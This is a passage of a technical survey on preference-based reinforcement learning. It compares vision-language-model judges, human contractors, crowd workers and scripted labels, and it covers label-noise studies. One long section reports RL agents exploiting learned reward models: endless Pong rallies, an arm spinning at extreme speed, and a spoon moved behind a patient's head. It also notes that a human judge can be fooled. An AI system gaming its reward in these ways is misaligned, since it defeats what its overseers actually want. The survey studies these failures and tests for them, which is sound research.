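A person may struggle to rank five similar images, but a model can do it in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images and trained the reward on the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model. This extends the Bradley-Terry model by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

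$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

The table shows success rates in percent over five runs. The oracle has access to the true reward.

| Method | Queries | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three | 728 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of four | 728 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of five | 728 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
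| Pairs, one prompt | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F, two prompts | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Oracle | – | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Rankings of five images didn't clearly beat pairs, even though each ranking implies ten comparisons per query. The standard errors reach 20 percentage points, so the differences between the methods in the table could easily be due to chance. Breaking each ranking into pairs did about as well as using it whole. The one apparent exception, on Button Press with five images, was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

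The gap to the oracle on two tasks is much larger, even with a 2026 model as the judge. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions to find tasks that worked, and the models they tested did poorly on grasping. But they trained for only 100,000 steps, with far fewer labels than Wang and colleagues used, so a longer run might close part of the gap.

### A cheap judge and a better one

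Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, give most of the work to LIV, a small model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. Their method, ROVED, adds up LIV's scores over each 50-step clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. It then checks the label against the reward model's own prediction:

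- If the reward model finds the label plausible, the program accepts it.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001, the program reverses it.
- If the probability lies in between, the program may send the pair to a better judge, which can be a person or a large vision-language model.

The better judge's answers also train small extra layers on top of LIV. The same layers learn to predict the action that led from one image to the next, which keeps the labels useful as the agent's behaviour changes.

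On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the better judge. On drawer opening, it needed 80 percent fewer. When ROVED reused the adapted layers on a related task, it needed 75 to 90 percent fewer answers than PEBBLE. LIV alone failed to learn the tasks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the better judge, ROVED with 10,000 answers matched or beat RL-VLM-F with 20,000.

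### Less labour, but whose preference?

The main argument for these judges is that they save human labour. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to make 20,000 comparisons. The models aren't much faster. Ghosh and colleagues give a figure of about 5 seconds per query, and Luu and colleagues needed about ten hours for 10,000 comparisons. But a model can run for hours unattended.

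The objection is that the agent learns how a model interprets a sentence rather than what a person prefers. The user who wanted a robot to hold a bag of chips by its edges could write "pick up the bag", and nothing in that instruction would lead a model to reject a grasp that crushes the chips. The user would have to anticipate the problem to mention the edges, whereas someone comparing clips would probably notice it.

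Even a simple goal can be ambiguous. Müller and Kudenko describe a robot that has moved an object closer to its target but lost its grip, and another that has made less progress but still holds the object firmly. Which is better depends on what the user values, and the sentence describing the goal doesn't specify that.

Writing the instruction can also amount to designing a reward. For the drawer task, Chen and colleagues tell the model to "maximise drawer opening", which is close to a formula for measuring progress.

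The experiments support the first argument, but only for goals that are easy to state and visible in an image. They hardly test the second, because the benchmarks' true rewards measure much the same thing as the sentences that state the goals. A model that recognises an open drawer may still be poor at judging how elegant a backflip is.

A hybrid such as ROVED could keep a person involved, but the person labels only pairs on which the vision-language model and the reward model don't clearly agree. If both models have learned the same misinterpretation, the program accepts the label and the person never sees the pair. Also showing the person a random sample of the accepted pairs would give them a chance to catch such mistakes.

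## Human labels compared with scripted labels

Replacing people with vision-language models raises the question of how much human judges differ from the scripts that provide labels in most experiments. Only a few studies have tested people in place of a script.

### Why researchers use scripts

Researchers use scripted labels mainly to save time. In the 2017 robot experiments, scripts labelled 98,000 comparisons across eight tasks, with three label budgets and five runs each. Human contractors would have needed 82 to 136 hours to do this, and testing a new version of the algorithm would have taken them as long again. A script also always gives the same answer to the same pair, so differences between two algorithms can't come from inconsistent judgments.

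Fatigue doesn't affect scripted labels, and a script can distinguish clips that look identical to a person. A cheetah that runs at 5.01 metres per second instead of 5.00 gets only 1.5 centimetres further in a 1.5-second clip. A script that adds up speeds always ranks the faster clip higher, while a person would call a tie or guess.

Scripted labels match the benchmark's goal exactly. If an agent trained on them scores badly, either the reward model didn't fit the labels or the agent didn't maximise the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that with human labels, a bad score may also mean that the judge made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score.

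### The contractors of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained one agent per robot task with 700 human labels. Depending on the task, these were as effective as roughly 350 to 700 scripted labels.

On the ant task, human labels did significantly better than scripted ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but adds it to the speed, so enough speed can make up for bad posture. Part of the advantage therefore came from the instructions. Scripted labels based on the same rule might have done just as well.

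The instructions for the reacher also differed slightly from the true reward. They said that being near the target for a while and far away for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Suppose the tip of the arm spends half of one clip on the target and half 20 centimetres away, and stays 10 centimetres away throughout a second clip. A penalty proportional to distance scores the two clips equally because the average distance is the same, but the judge had to prefer the second.

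These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from one run, while each scripted result is an average of five. The labellers also differed by task. Because time was short, one of the researchers judged the reacher and half-cheetah clips, while contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged the rest. On the hopper, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

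For Atari, the contractors supplied 5,500 labels per game, again for a single run. On most games, the agents did about as well as with 5,500 scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as with 3,300 scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because the contractors made mistakes, judged the same run inconsistently with one another, and worked at uneven hours. If someone labels 1,000 pairs in one afternoon, all the clips show the agent at nearly the same stage of training.

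Two games differed from this pattern. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, human labels worked much better than scripted ones. The scripted labels gave credit only for passing cars, while the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on the contractors' labels outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

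### Mistakes and different goals

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Their agents first imitated an expert's recordings and then learned from either 3,400 or 6,800 human labels, with one run for each number of labels. Human labels did better than scripted ones only in BeamRider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equal in most of the other games.

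The contractors gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. To measure the effect, the researchers made the script give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' had little effect on performance in most games but considerably reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

A likely reason is that points are rare in that game. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons include 20 in which one clip scores points, and the other 980 should be ties. A judge who errs 5 percent of the time gets 19 of the 20 right but reports a preference in 49 of the ties, so the reward model receives more false preferences than true ones.

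Human labels differed from scripted labels partly because the judges made mistakes and partly because their goals differed from the game designers' goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges punished the agent for dying, which costs no points in the game, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then benefit from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

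The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. Yet rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro the year before. The difference may be that an agent that keeps catching up with a car will eventually pass it, while an agent in a maze can repeatedly collect a reward for approaching a ladder without ever climbing it.

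Human judges also missed small differences, but this did little harm. In Qbert, the reward model trained on their labels didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within a 25-step clip, while the one trained on scripted labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards followed the game's score well.

### Scripts with deliberate flaws

The flawed scripts in the B-Pref benchmark let researchers study weaknesses in human labels without hiring anyone. Lee and colleagues introduce one flaw at a time to measure its effect separately.

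Their short-sighted script multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $0.9^{H-t}$. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then account for 65 percent of the total weight, and the first step counts less than a hundredth as much as the last. Two other scripts declare a tie or skip a pair according to the threshold

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. If that return is 400 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 20 and the threshold is 2. One script calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than 2, and the other skips the pair if neither total reaches 2. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so these scripts become more demanding.

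Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two Meta-World tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from correct labels, including those from scripts that marked some pairs as ties or skipped them. They often did badly when the script reversed 10 percent of its labels or chose them at random using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula.

The scripts that called ties or skipped pairs did better than the perfect script on the four-legged robot. The perfect script must pick a winner between two nearly identical clips, and the reward model is then trained to reproduce a difference that hardly matters. People who can't see such differences may therefore give labels that are nearly as useful, as long as they call a tie instead of guessing.

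Lee and colleagues also tried to make PEBBLE less sensitive to wrong labels and found only marginal gains. They describe their method as following the 2017 and 2018 work, but that work corrected the predicted probability, while they changed the label from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05. If the judge picks a clip whose predicted total reward is 10 lower than the other's, the earlier correction almost cancels that answer's effect. With the softened label, the slope of the loss is 0.95, nearly as large as with no correction. The original correction might therefore have helped more.

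### Errors on particular kinds of pairs

People are equally likely to press the wrong key by accident on any pair, but they probably make most of their errors on confusing pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested scripts whose errors depend on the clips. One script tends to mislabel pairs of similar clips. Another tends to mislabel pairs for which the reward model currently predicts nearly equal total rewards, and a third tends to mislabel pairs in which the robots use very different amounts of torque.

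The agents learned with *RIME* (2024), a method designed to cope with wrong labels. It keeps a label that is close to the reward model's prediction and reverses one that differs strongly from it. This works well for random errors on obvious pairs. But if the model predicts a probability near 0.5, either label is plausible, so the method can't detect the wrong one.

The table shows average returns over five runs, where a perfect score is about 1,000. The percentages are the shares of wrong labels.

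| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Different torques | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Close predicted totals | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar clips and close predicted totals | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

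Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of non-random error on the three robots. With 10 percent wrong labels, these errors did more damage than random ones in 20 of the 24 cases. With 30 percent, they did more damage in 18 cases, but most did less on the walker. Scores varied widely between runs. On the quadruped with 10 percent wrong labels, the average scores for random errors and for the combination in the last row differed by 249. That difference is uncertain because the standard deviations were 270 and 179, respectively.

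Some of these scripts also give worse labels than a person who can't tell two clips apart. That person would guess and be right about half the time. When 30 percent of labels are wrong at random, 70 percent are still right for every kind of pair. But the script that mislabels pairs with close predicted totals is always wrong about the closest pairs, so it consistently trains the reward model to prefer the wrong clip in those pairs.

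A test with a small vision-language model suggests that labeling errors on pairs of similar images can be fairly harmless. The model gave wrong labels for 46 percent of the CartPole pairs, mostly on such pairs, and the agent still learned the task. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no special protection against wrong labels. RIME came first in only 6 percent of the cheetah settings, 37 percent of the walker settings and 44 percent of the quadruped settings. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that RIME handles non-random errors poorly. But four equally good methods would each come first 25 percent of the time, and RIME exceeded that rate on the walker and the quadruped. On the cheetah, SURF was often the worst, possibly because it trains on its own predictions, which amplifies the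 effect of wrong labels.

Li and colleagues did not use human judges. They leave measuring how often people make these kinds of errors to future studies.

### Crowd workers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with people in *Uni-RLHF*, paying about 100 crowd workers to compare recorded clips. The workers were aged 18 to 45 and had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They received a description of each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in pairs that experts had already judged, and discarded labels from workers whose accuracy on these pairs was too low.

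In a trial on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the final labels matched the experts' labels 98 percent of the time, a much higher rate than the 2018 contractors achieved. However, a filter like this removes both careless workers and those who have a different idea of good driving.

The agents learned offline from recordings scored with the help of the workers' labels. The table shows averages over three runs of implicit Q-learning. The first three rows use the simpler of two reward networks and give scores on a scale where 100 is expert level. The last row gives a success rate in percent.

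| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, walker and half-cheetah, nine datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Ant in a maze, six datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, nine datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, three scenarios | 70 | 63 | 71 |

On the robot tasks, agents trained with crowd labels did nearly as well as agents trained with scripted ones. But offline agents can do well even with poor rewards, so the close match is weaker evidence that the crowd labels were good.

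In the driving task, the agent succeeded on 70 percent of left turns with crowd labels, compared with 53 percent with the handwritten reward. Yuan and colleagues also describe its driving with crowd labels as more cautious and more respectful of the rules. The handwritten reward combines eight factors, which people may balance more sensibly than a formula does.

In tests on five Atari games with 2,000 comparisons each, crowd labels led to higher average scores than scripted labels in every game. The differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong were smaller than the standard deviation between runs, but the gaps were much larger in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171).

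These are two of the games in which human labels had done badly before. In Breakout, the difference may come from offline learning. An agent that has to stay close to recorded play has less chance to discover that dropping the ball leads to an easy hit. The workers' partial credit for hitting the ball could then help without encouraging the agent to drop it.

### Judges whose standards change

A person's standards can also change during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who had continuously rated agents on a scale from −1 to 1 while watching them learn. Each person spent 5 minutes on a bowling game and 10 minutes on each of two other games, a treasure hunt and hide and seek. The agents in all three games learned from images.

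Ji and Chen used a pretrained image encoder to identify similar stretches of behaviour and found that the same person often rated them very differently. They suspect that people at first reward an agent for trying things out but later expect it to reach the goal. The plots are consistent with this but don't prove it, since inattention would also produce different ratings for similar behaviour.

They solve this by converting the ratings into comparisons, but only between moments that are close together. Suppose a viewer early in training gives 0.6 for wandering and 0.1 for standing still. Later, the same viewer gives 0.2 for wandering and 0.8 for heading straight to the treasure. A model that predicts ratings has to assign wandering a value between 0.2 and 0.6. Comparisons within each period are consistent with each other, since wandering beats standing still in the first and heading for the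 treasure beats wandering in the second.

The program takes a window of ten successive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs among them. It counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range. Ten minutes of watching produce about 1,200 ratings, which give nearly 10,800 different pairs if the window moves forward one rating at a time. The pairs add no information to the ratings, but they leave out comparisons between distant moments, when the viewer may have had different standards.

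A second version trains a separate reward model for each viewer and decides which of two clips is better by a vote among the models, which reduces the influence of inattentive viewers. Ji and Chen report that when a viewer gave good feedback, the individual version beat models that predict ratings, and that voting worked well across the whole group. In the more complex tasks, voting also beat an expert-designed reward. However, a vote can mask real disagreement even when no viewer has made a mistake. If 30 viewers want the agent to hide and 20 want it to run, the combined labels favour hiding.

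### When disagreement isn't error

In the drone study *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, the handwritten reward agreed with the person on 60.7 percent of the pairs, so a script that used it would have contradicted the person on about 39 percent. If these disagreements were random errors, learning should have been very difficult. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 40 percent random errors reduced the average return to 120 on the walker and 102 on the quadruped.

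The drone learned the loop from the person's choices, so those choices must have been fairly consistent with each other. Even if the person made random mistakes in 10 percent of comparisons, the highest rate among the 2018 contractors, their actual preferences would still have differed from the reward on about 37 percent of the pairs. This estimate accounts for both the mistakes that would have created a disagreement with the reward and those that would have hidden a real one.

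In the same study, Geles and colleagues also report that their method reached 88.4 percent of the performance of an agent trained on the handwritten reward, compared with 55.2 percent for an earlier preference-based method. This is a large improvement in learning from comparisons, but these figures use the handwritten reward as the standard, and the person often disagreed with that reward about which flight was better. To find out which policy people prefer, the researchers would have to show them flights by both and ask.

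## When the policy exploits the learned reward

A learned reward can fail even if the judge answers every question correctly. The agent may find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but no judge would have chosen, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. This differs from a judge teaching a goal other than the benchmark's, because here the agent's behaviour satisfies neither the judge nor the benchmark.

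### Why training finds the errors

The comparisons determine the reward only near behaviour that appeared in the clips. Elsewhere the network's output may be too high or too low. The agent just avoids unfamiliar movements that the network underrates, but training makes the ones it overrates more frequent. This often takes the policy further from the clips, where the reward model is even less reliable.

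An agent with more behaviours to choose from can find larger errors in the learned reward. Suppose the behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward is then overrated by an average of 1.5 if there are 10 behaviours, 3.2 if there are 1,000 and 4.9 if there are a million. Real errors aren't independent, because a network gives similar postures similar rewards. But a robot with continuous torques still has far more distinct behaviours than an agent on a grid of 50 cells, where a judge could see every cell in a few dozen clips.

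Continuous quantities can also leave the range covered by the clips. Reward networks for robots are usually piecewise linear, so the reward extrapolates linearly far outside the training data. Suppose the joint velocities in the clips lie between −5 and 5, and the network has accidentally learned to add 0.02 to the reward for each unit of velocity. Within the clips, this changes the reward of a step by at most 0.1, too little to make many predictions wrong. At a velocity of 200, it adds 4 per step, which may be more than the agent can get by doing the task.

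Pixel brightness has a fixed range, so it can't grow without limit in this way. However, the clips cover only a tiny share of possible images, and any visible detail that happened to accompany success in them can raise the learned reward.

### Labels only from the start of training

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting clip comparisons only at the start of training, using 700 scripted labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

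The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. In Pong, an untrained agent often misses the ball but rarely scores. Its clips give plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good, which probably explains the endless rallies. An endless rally scores 0 in the game, much better than losing every point, so someone who looked only at the score might think the agent was halfway to learning the game.

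### New agents on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models that were better, since each came from the most successful run on its game with 6,800 labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents still did much worse than the original ones. In the one run the researchers plotted for each of these games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

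Each of these reward models had already trained a successful agent. One weakness was the timing of the predicted reward, which matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives at the wrong moment. Suppose taking a key is worth 100 points, but the reward model spreads that credit over the steps leading up to it. An agent that walks to the key and takes it collects the credit once, but one that keeps stepping towards the key and back may collect part of it hundreds of times. Nothing in the original clips would contradict this reward if the original agent always went on to take the key.

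### How well continued labelling works

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the learned reward when new labels kept arriving. Scores sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the agents recovered.

How soon the judge can reject an exploit depends on how much of the agent's time it takes up. By the end of a run, the judge received only about five comparisons, or ten clips, for every 100,000 steps. If the exploit takes up 20 percent of the agent's time, the chance that at least one of the ten clips shows it is 89 percent. If it takes up 1 percent, the chance is 10 percent, and the judge may not see it for a million steps. Even then, the correction for random answers may keep a single answer from changing the learned reward much.

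The evidence for continued labelling is encouraging but limited. It comes from nine games, and in most runs the labels came from a script that used the true score and so could detect any exploit. A human judge can be fooled, as the one watching the simulated claw was. The test with a frozen reward model also replaced the agent with an inexperienced one, so stopping the labels may not be the only cause of its result. PEBBLE kept the original agents for its walking robots when the labels ran out, and they still matched agents trained on the true reward. Freezing a reward model is therefore not always harmful, at least on a simple task with an agent that has already begun to do well.

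A learned reward that works for the original agent can fail for a new one, even if nothing else changes. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained half-cheetah agents for between 1 million and 8 million total steps, using the same number of scripted comparisons each time. They then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it, for a total of 50 new agents per training length. Training the original agents for longer raised their returns but lowered those of the new agents.

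The mix of clips may explain this. In one of the runs with 8 million steps, most clips showed fast running, while the clips from a run with 1 million steps covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on good running may have little basis for scoring a new agent's early flailing. The problem can arise even with a simple goal, since the half-cheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the network's inputs.

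McKinney and colleagues also used a tiny two-room environment, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the clips hardly covered the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave parts of it very high rewards. Many new agents trained on single networks earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. If the networks' errors are independent, the average of five has a typical error 45 percent as large as that of one. The researchers demonstrated the benefit of averaging only in the two-room environment, not on the half-cheetah.

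How much these failures matter depends on what the reward is for. Someone who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model, and continued labelling works well for this. But reusing the reward with a better algorithm or a different network requires it to work for an agent trained from scratch.

### Features that only accompany success

A reward model can also fail even when its training clips include plenty of good and bad behaviour. One such failure is causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that accompanied success in the clips but didn't cause it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with a simulated arm that feeds a patient with a spoon.

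The spoon nearly always approaches from in front of the face. Let $d$ be its position relative to the mouth along this line, negative in front and positive behind. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, $-|d|$. When the spoon is in front, $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a reward of $d$ fits those clips just as well. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −20 and $d$ is +20. The learned reward behaved much like $d$, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

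To collect clips, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. A script compared all pairs among 324 complete runs, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. Another 60 runs provided 1,770 comparisons for testing. The researchers then used the reward models to train new policies for a million steps. The table shows averages over three runs.

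| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learning algorithm found policies that earned more of the learned reward than the successful policies did. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not the algorithm.

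In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly scored a run with a folded arm below one that reached the target. But high joint speeds were slightly more common in good runs, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in the clips.

More comparisons helped only a little here. The arm succeeded 4 percent of the time with 780 comparisons and 10 percent of the time with 67 times as many. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, helped far more. Removing inputs didn't help with feeding, because the true reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth and the network had learned the wrong function of that position.

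Missing inputs are harmful too. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in one version of the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

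They also tried two remedies. The first penalised behaviour unlike the clips, as measured by another network trained to tell the two apart. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit that network as well. The second was to continue labelling. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten new runs from the current policy with each other and with the old runs, then trained the reward model and the policy further. The policy still did badly.

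This experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on new labels alone, although Tien and colleagues call it preliminary. It differs from the Atari experiments in two ways that may matter. The reward model started out confidently wrong after training on a large fixed dataset, and each new comparison covered a whole run instead of a short clip. New labels may work better if they are added before the wrong reward is well established.

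Small discrete tasks can have the same problem. A small grid limits how far a quantity can leave its usual range, but two features can still always occur together. In Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, an agent crosses a small grid with a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may reward the agent for standing still anywhere. The paper's remedy is to rank the recordings that should reveal most about the reward. On a version with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five runs learned the wrong goal. Chen et al. describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

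### Asking for the reason

In a comparison, a person picks the better clip without explaining the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger".

A frozen language model turns the task description into a list of numbers $\theta$ and the reason into another list $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns each clip $\tau$ into a list $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length, and the clip's reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. The program splits each clip's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason,

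$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi$$

and a remainder at right angles to it. Each part contributes its own share of the reward.

Suppose the reason points along the first of two axes, $\theta$ is (0.8, 0.6), and the preferred and rejected clips have the lists (2, 1) and (1, −1). Their rewards are 2.2 and 0.2. The difference is 2.0, of which 0.8 lies along the reason and 1.2 is the remainder. An ordinary reward model would predict the judge's choice with probability 0.88, wherever the difference came from. ReCouPLe computes the probability from the part along the reason alone, which gives 0.69, so training has to increase that part. A strict version also penalises the square of the remainder, here 1.44. A looser version only pushes the part along the reason to be larger than the remainder.

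The tests used a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training clips for picking up a cube, and always blue in those for placing or pushing one. The researchers then swapped the colours. In a separate Meta-World test, they swapped the background colours that had distinguished good clips from bad ones during training. The table shows how often, in percent, the reward models still gave the better clip the higher reward.

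| Test | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, state vectors, cubes swapped | 54 | 60 | 82 | 63 |
| Place, state vectors, cubes swapped | 83 | 82 | 94 | 81 |
| Pick up, images, cubes swapped | 17 | 17 | 71 | 43 |
| Push, images, cubes swapped | 61 | 67 | 99 | 93 |
| Meta-World Push, background swapped | 23 | 37 | 71 | 79 |
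| Meta-World Push-Wall, background swapped | 11 | 23 | 76 | 90 |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so 17 percent means that the model was still relying on colour. With the original colours, the same single-task model had been right 83 percent of the time. A change of background had already confused the 2017 Enduro agent, and these tests show how much a reward model can depend on such a detail. When ReCouPLe learned four cube tasks instead of two from images, both versions were right at least 96 percent of the time after the swap.

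The variety of tasks probably matters as much as the reasons. If the larger cube were red in every clip, the encoder could place redness along the direction for "larger" and still fit all the answers. This is harder when the same reason accompanies red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another.

To test transfer, Hwang and colleagues trained on three Meta-World tasks, with 2,000 comparisons and reasons for each, and tested on a fourth, Pick-Place, for which the models had no comparisons. Accuracy was 55 percent without reasons, 66 percent with the strict version and 63 percent with the looser one. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often on the new task. The accuracy result is modest, since 55 percent is hardly better than guessing and the test had only 100 pairs. On one training task, reasons lowered accuracy from 89 percent to 84 percent with the strict version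 and 82 percent with the looser one.

Not every comparison needs a reason. The strict version was right on 78 percent of the swapped pick-up pairs when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, and on 82 percent when all of them did. Accuracy rose to 87 percent when the researchers replaced the single sentence with 16 different phrasings.

All the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, and all the robots were simulated. People may give incomplete reasons or mention a feature that didn't decide their preference. Even correct reasons would leave some confusions unresolved. For example, "the spoon is closer to the mouth" doesn't determine how a reward model will score a spoon behind the head if no clip shows one.

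### Testing a reward model

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak test of a reward model because the held-out clips come from the same collection as the training clips. It can reveal memorisation, but not what the model predicts for behaviour outside that collection, which the policy may produce. Tien and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, some models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 percent accuracy that had been trained on less data.

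The most direct check is to freeze the reward model, train a new agent on it from scratch and evaluate that agent with the true reward, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. This requires another full training run, and ideally several. When the agent learns from a fixed dataset, the test should also include plain imitation as a baseline, since a policy trained on good recordings can perform well even if the learned reward is bad. Hwang and colleagues made this comparison on the cube tasks, and policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards beat imitation of the same recordings.

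If the new agent fails, comparing the learned reward it receives with the learned reward a known good policy receives helps to find the cause. On the half-cheetah, one of Tien and colleagues' reward models gave 191 to the agent trained on it and 816 to the good policy. The model ranked the two correctly, so the learning algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. In the spinning arm's case, the model ranked the failed agent above the good policy.

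Researchers can also compare the learned reward with the true one directly, using a distance called EPIC that ignores differences that can't change which policy is best. The distance depends on the data used to measure it. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward network, and found that the larger one was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the states that policies visited while training on the learned rewards (0.71 against 0.60).

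Swapping a suspicious feature, as in the colour tests, takes less computation than training an agent. In Hwang and colleagues' Meta-World transfer experiments, accuracy outside the training conditions correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies, though the experiments compared only a few training methods. A swap test requires someone to suspect the right feature first, and saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to each input, can suggest candidates. In the reaching task, they showed that the reward rose with joint speed and, along one axis, with distance from the target.

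Outside a benchmark there is no true reward, so EPIC can't be used, and a rising learned reward doesn't show that the agent is improving. A person can still watch the new agent and compare its highest-scoring clips with clips of behaviour known to be good. Overrated behaviour is most likely to appear in the agent's highest-scoring clips, and a random sample of old clips may not contain it.
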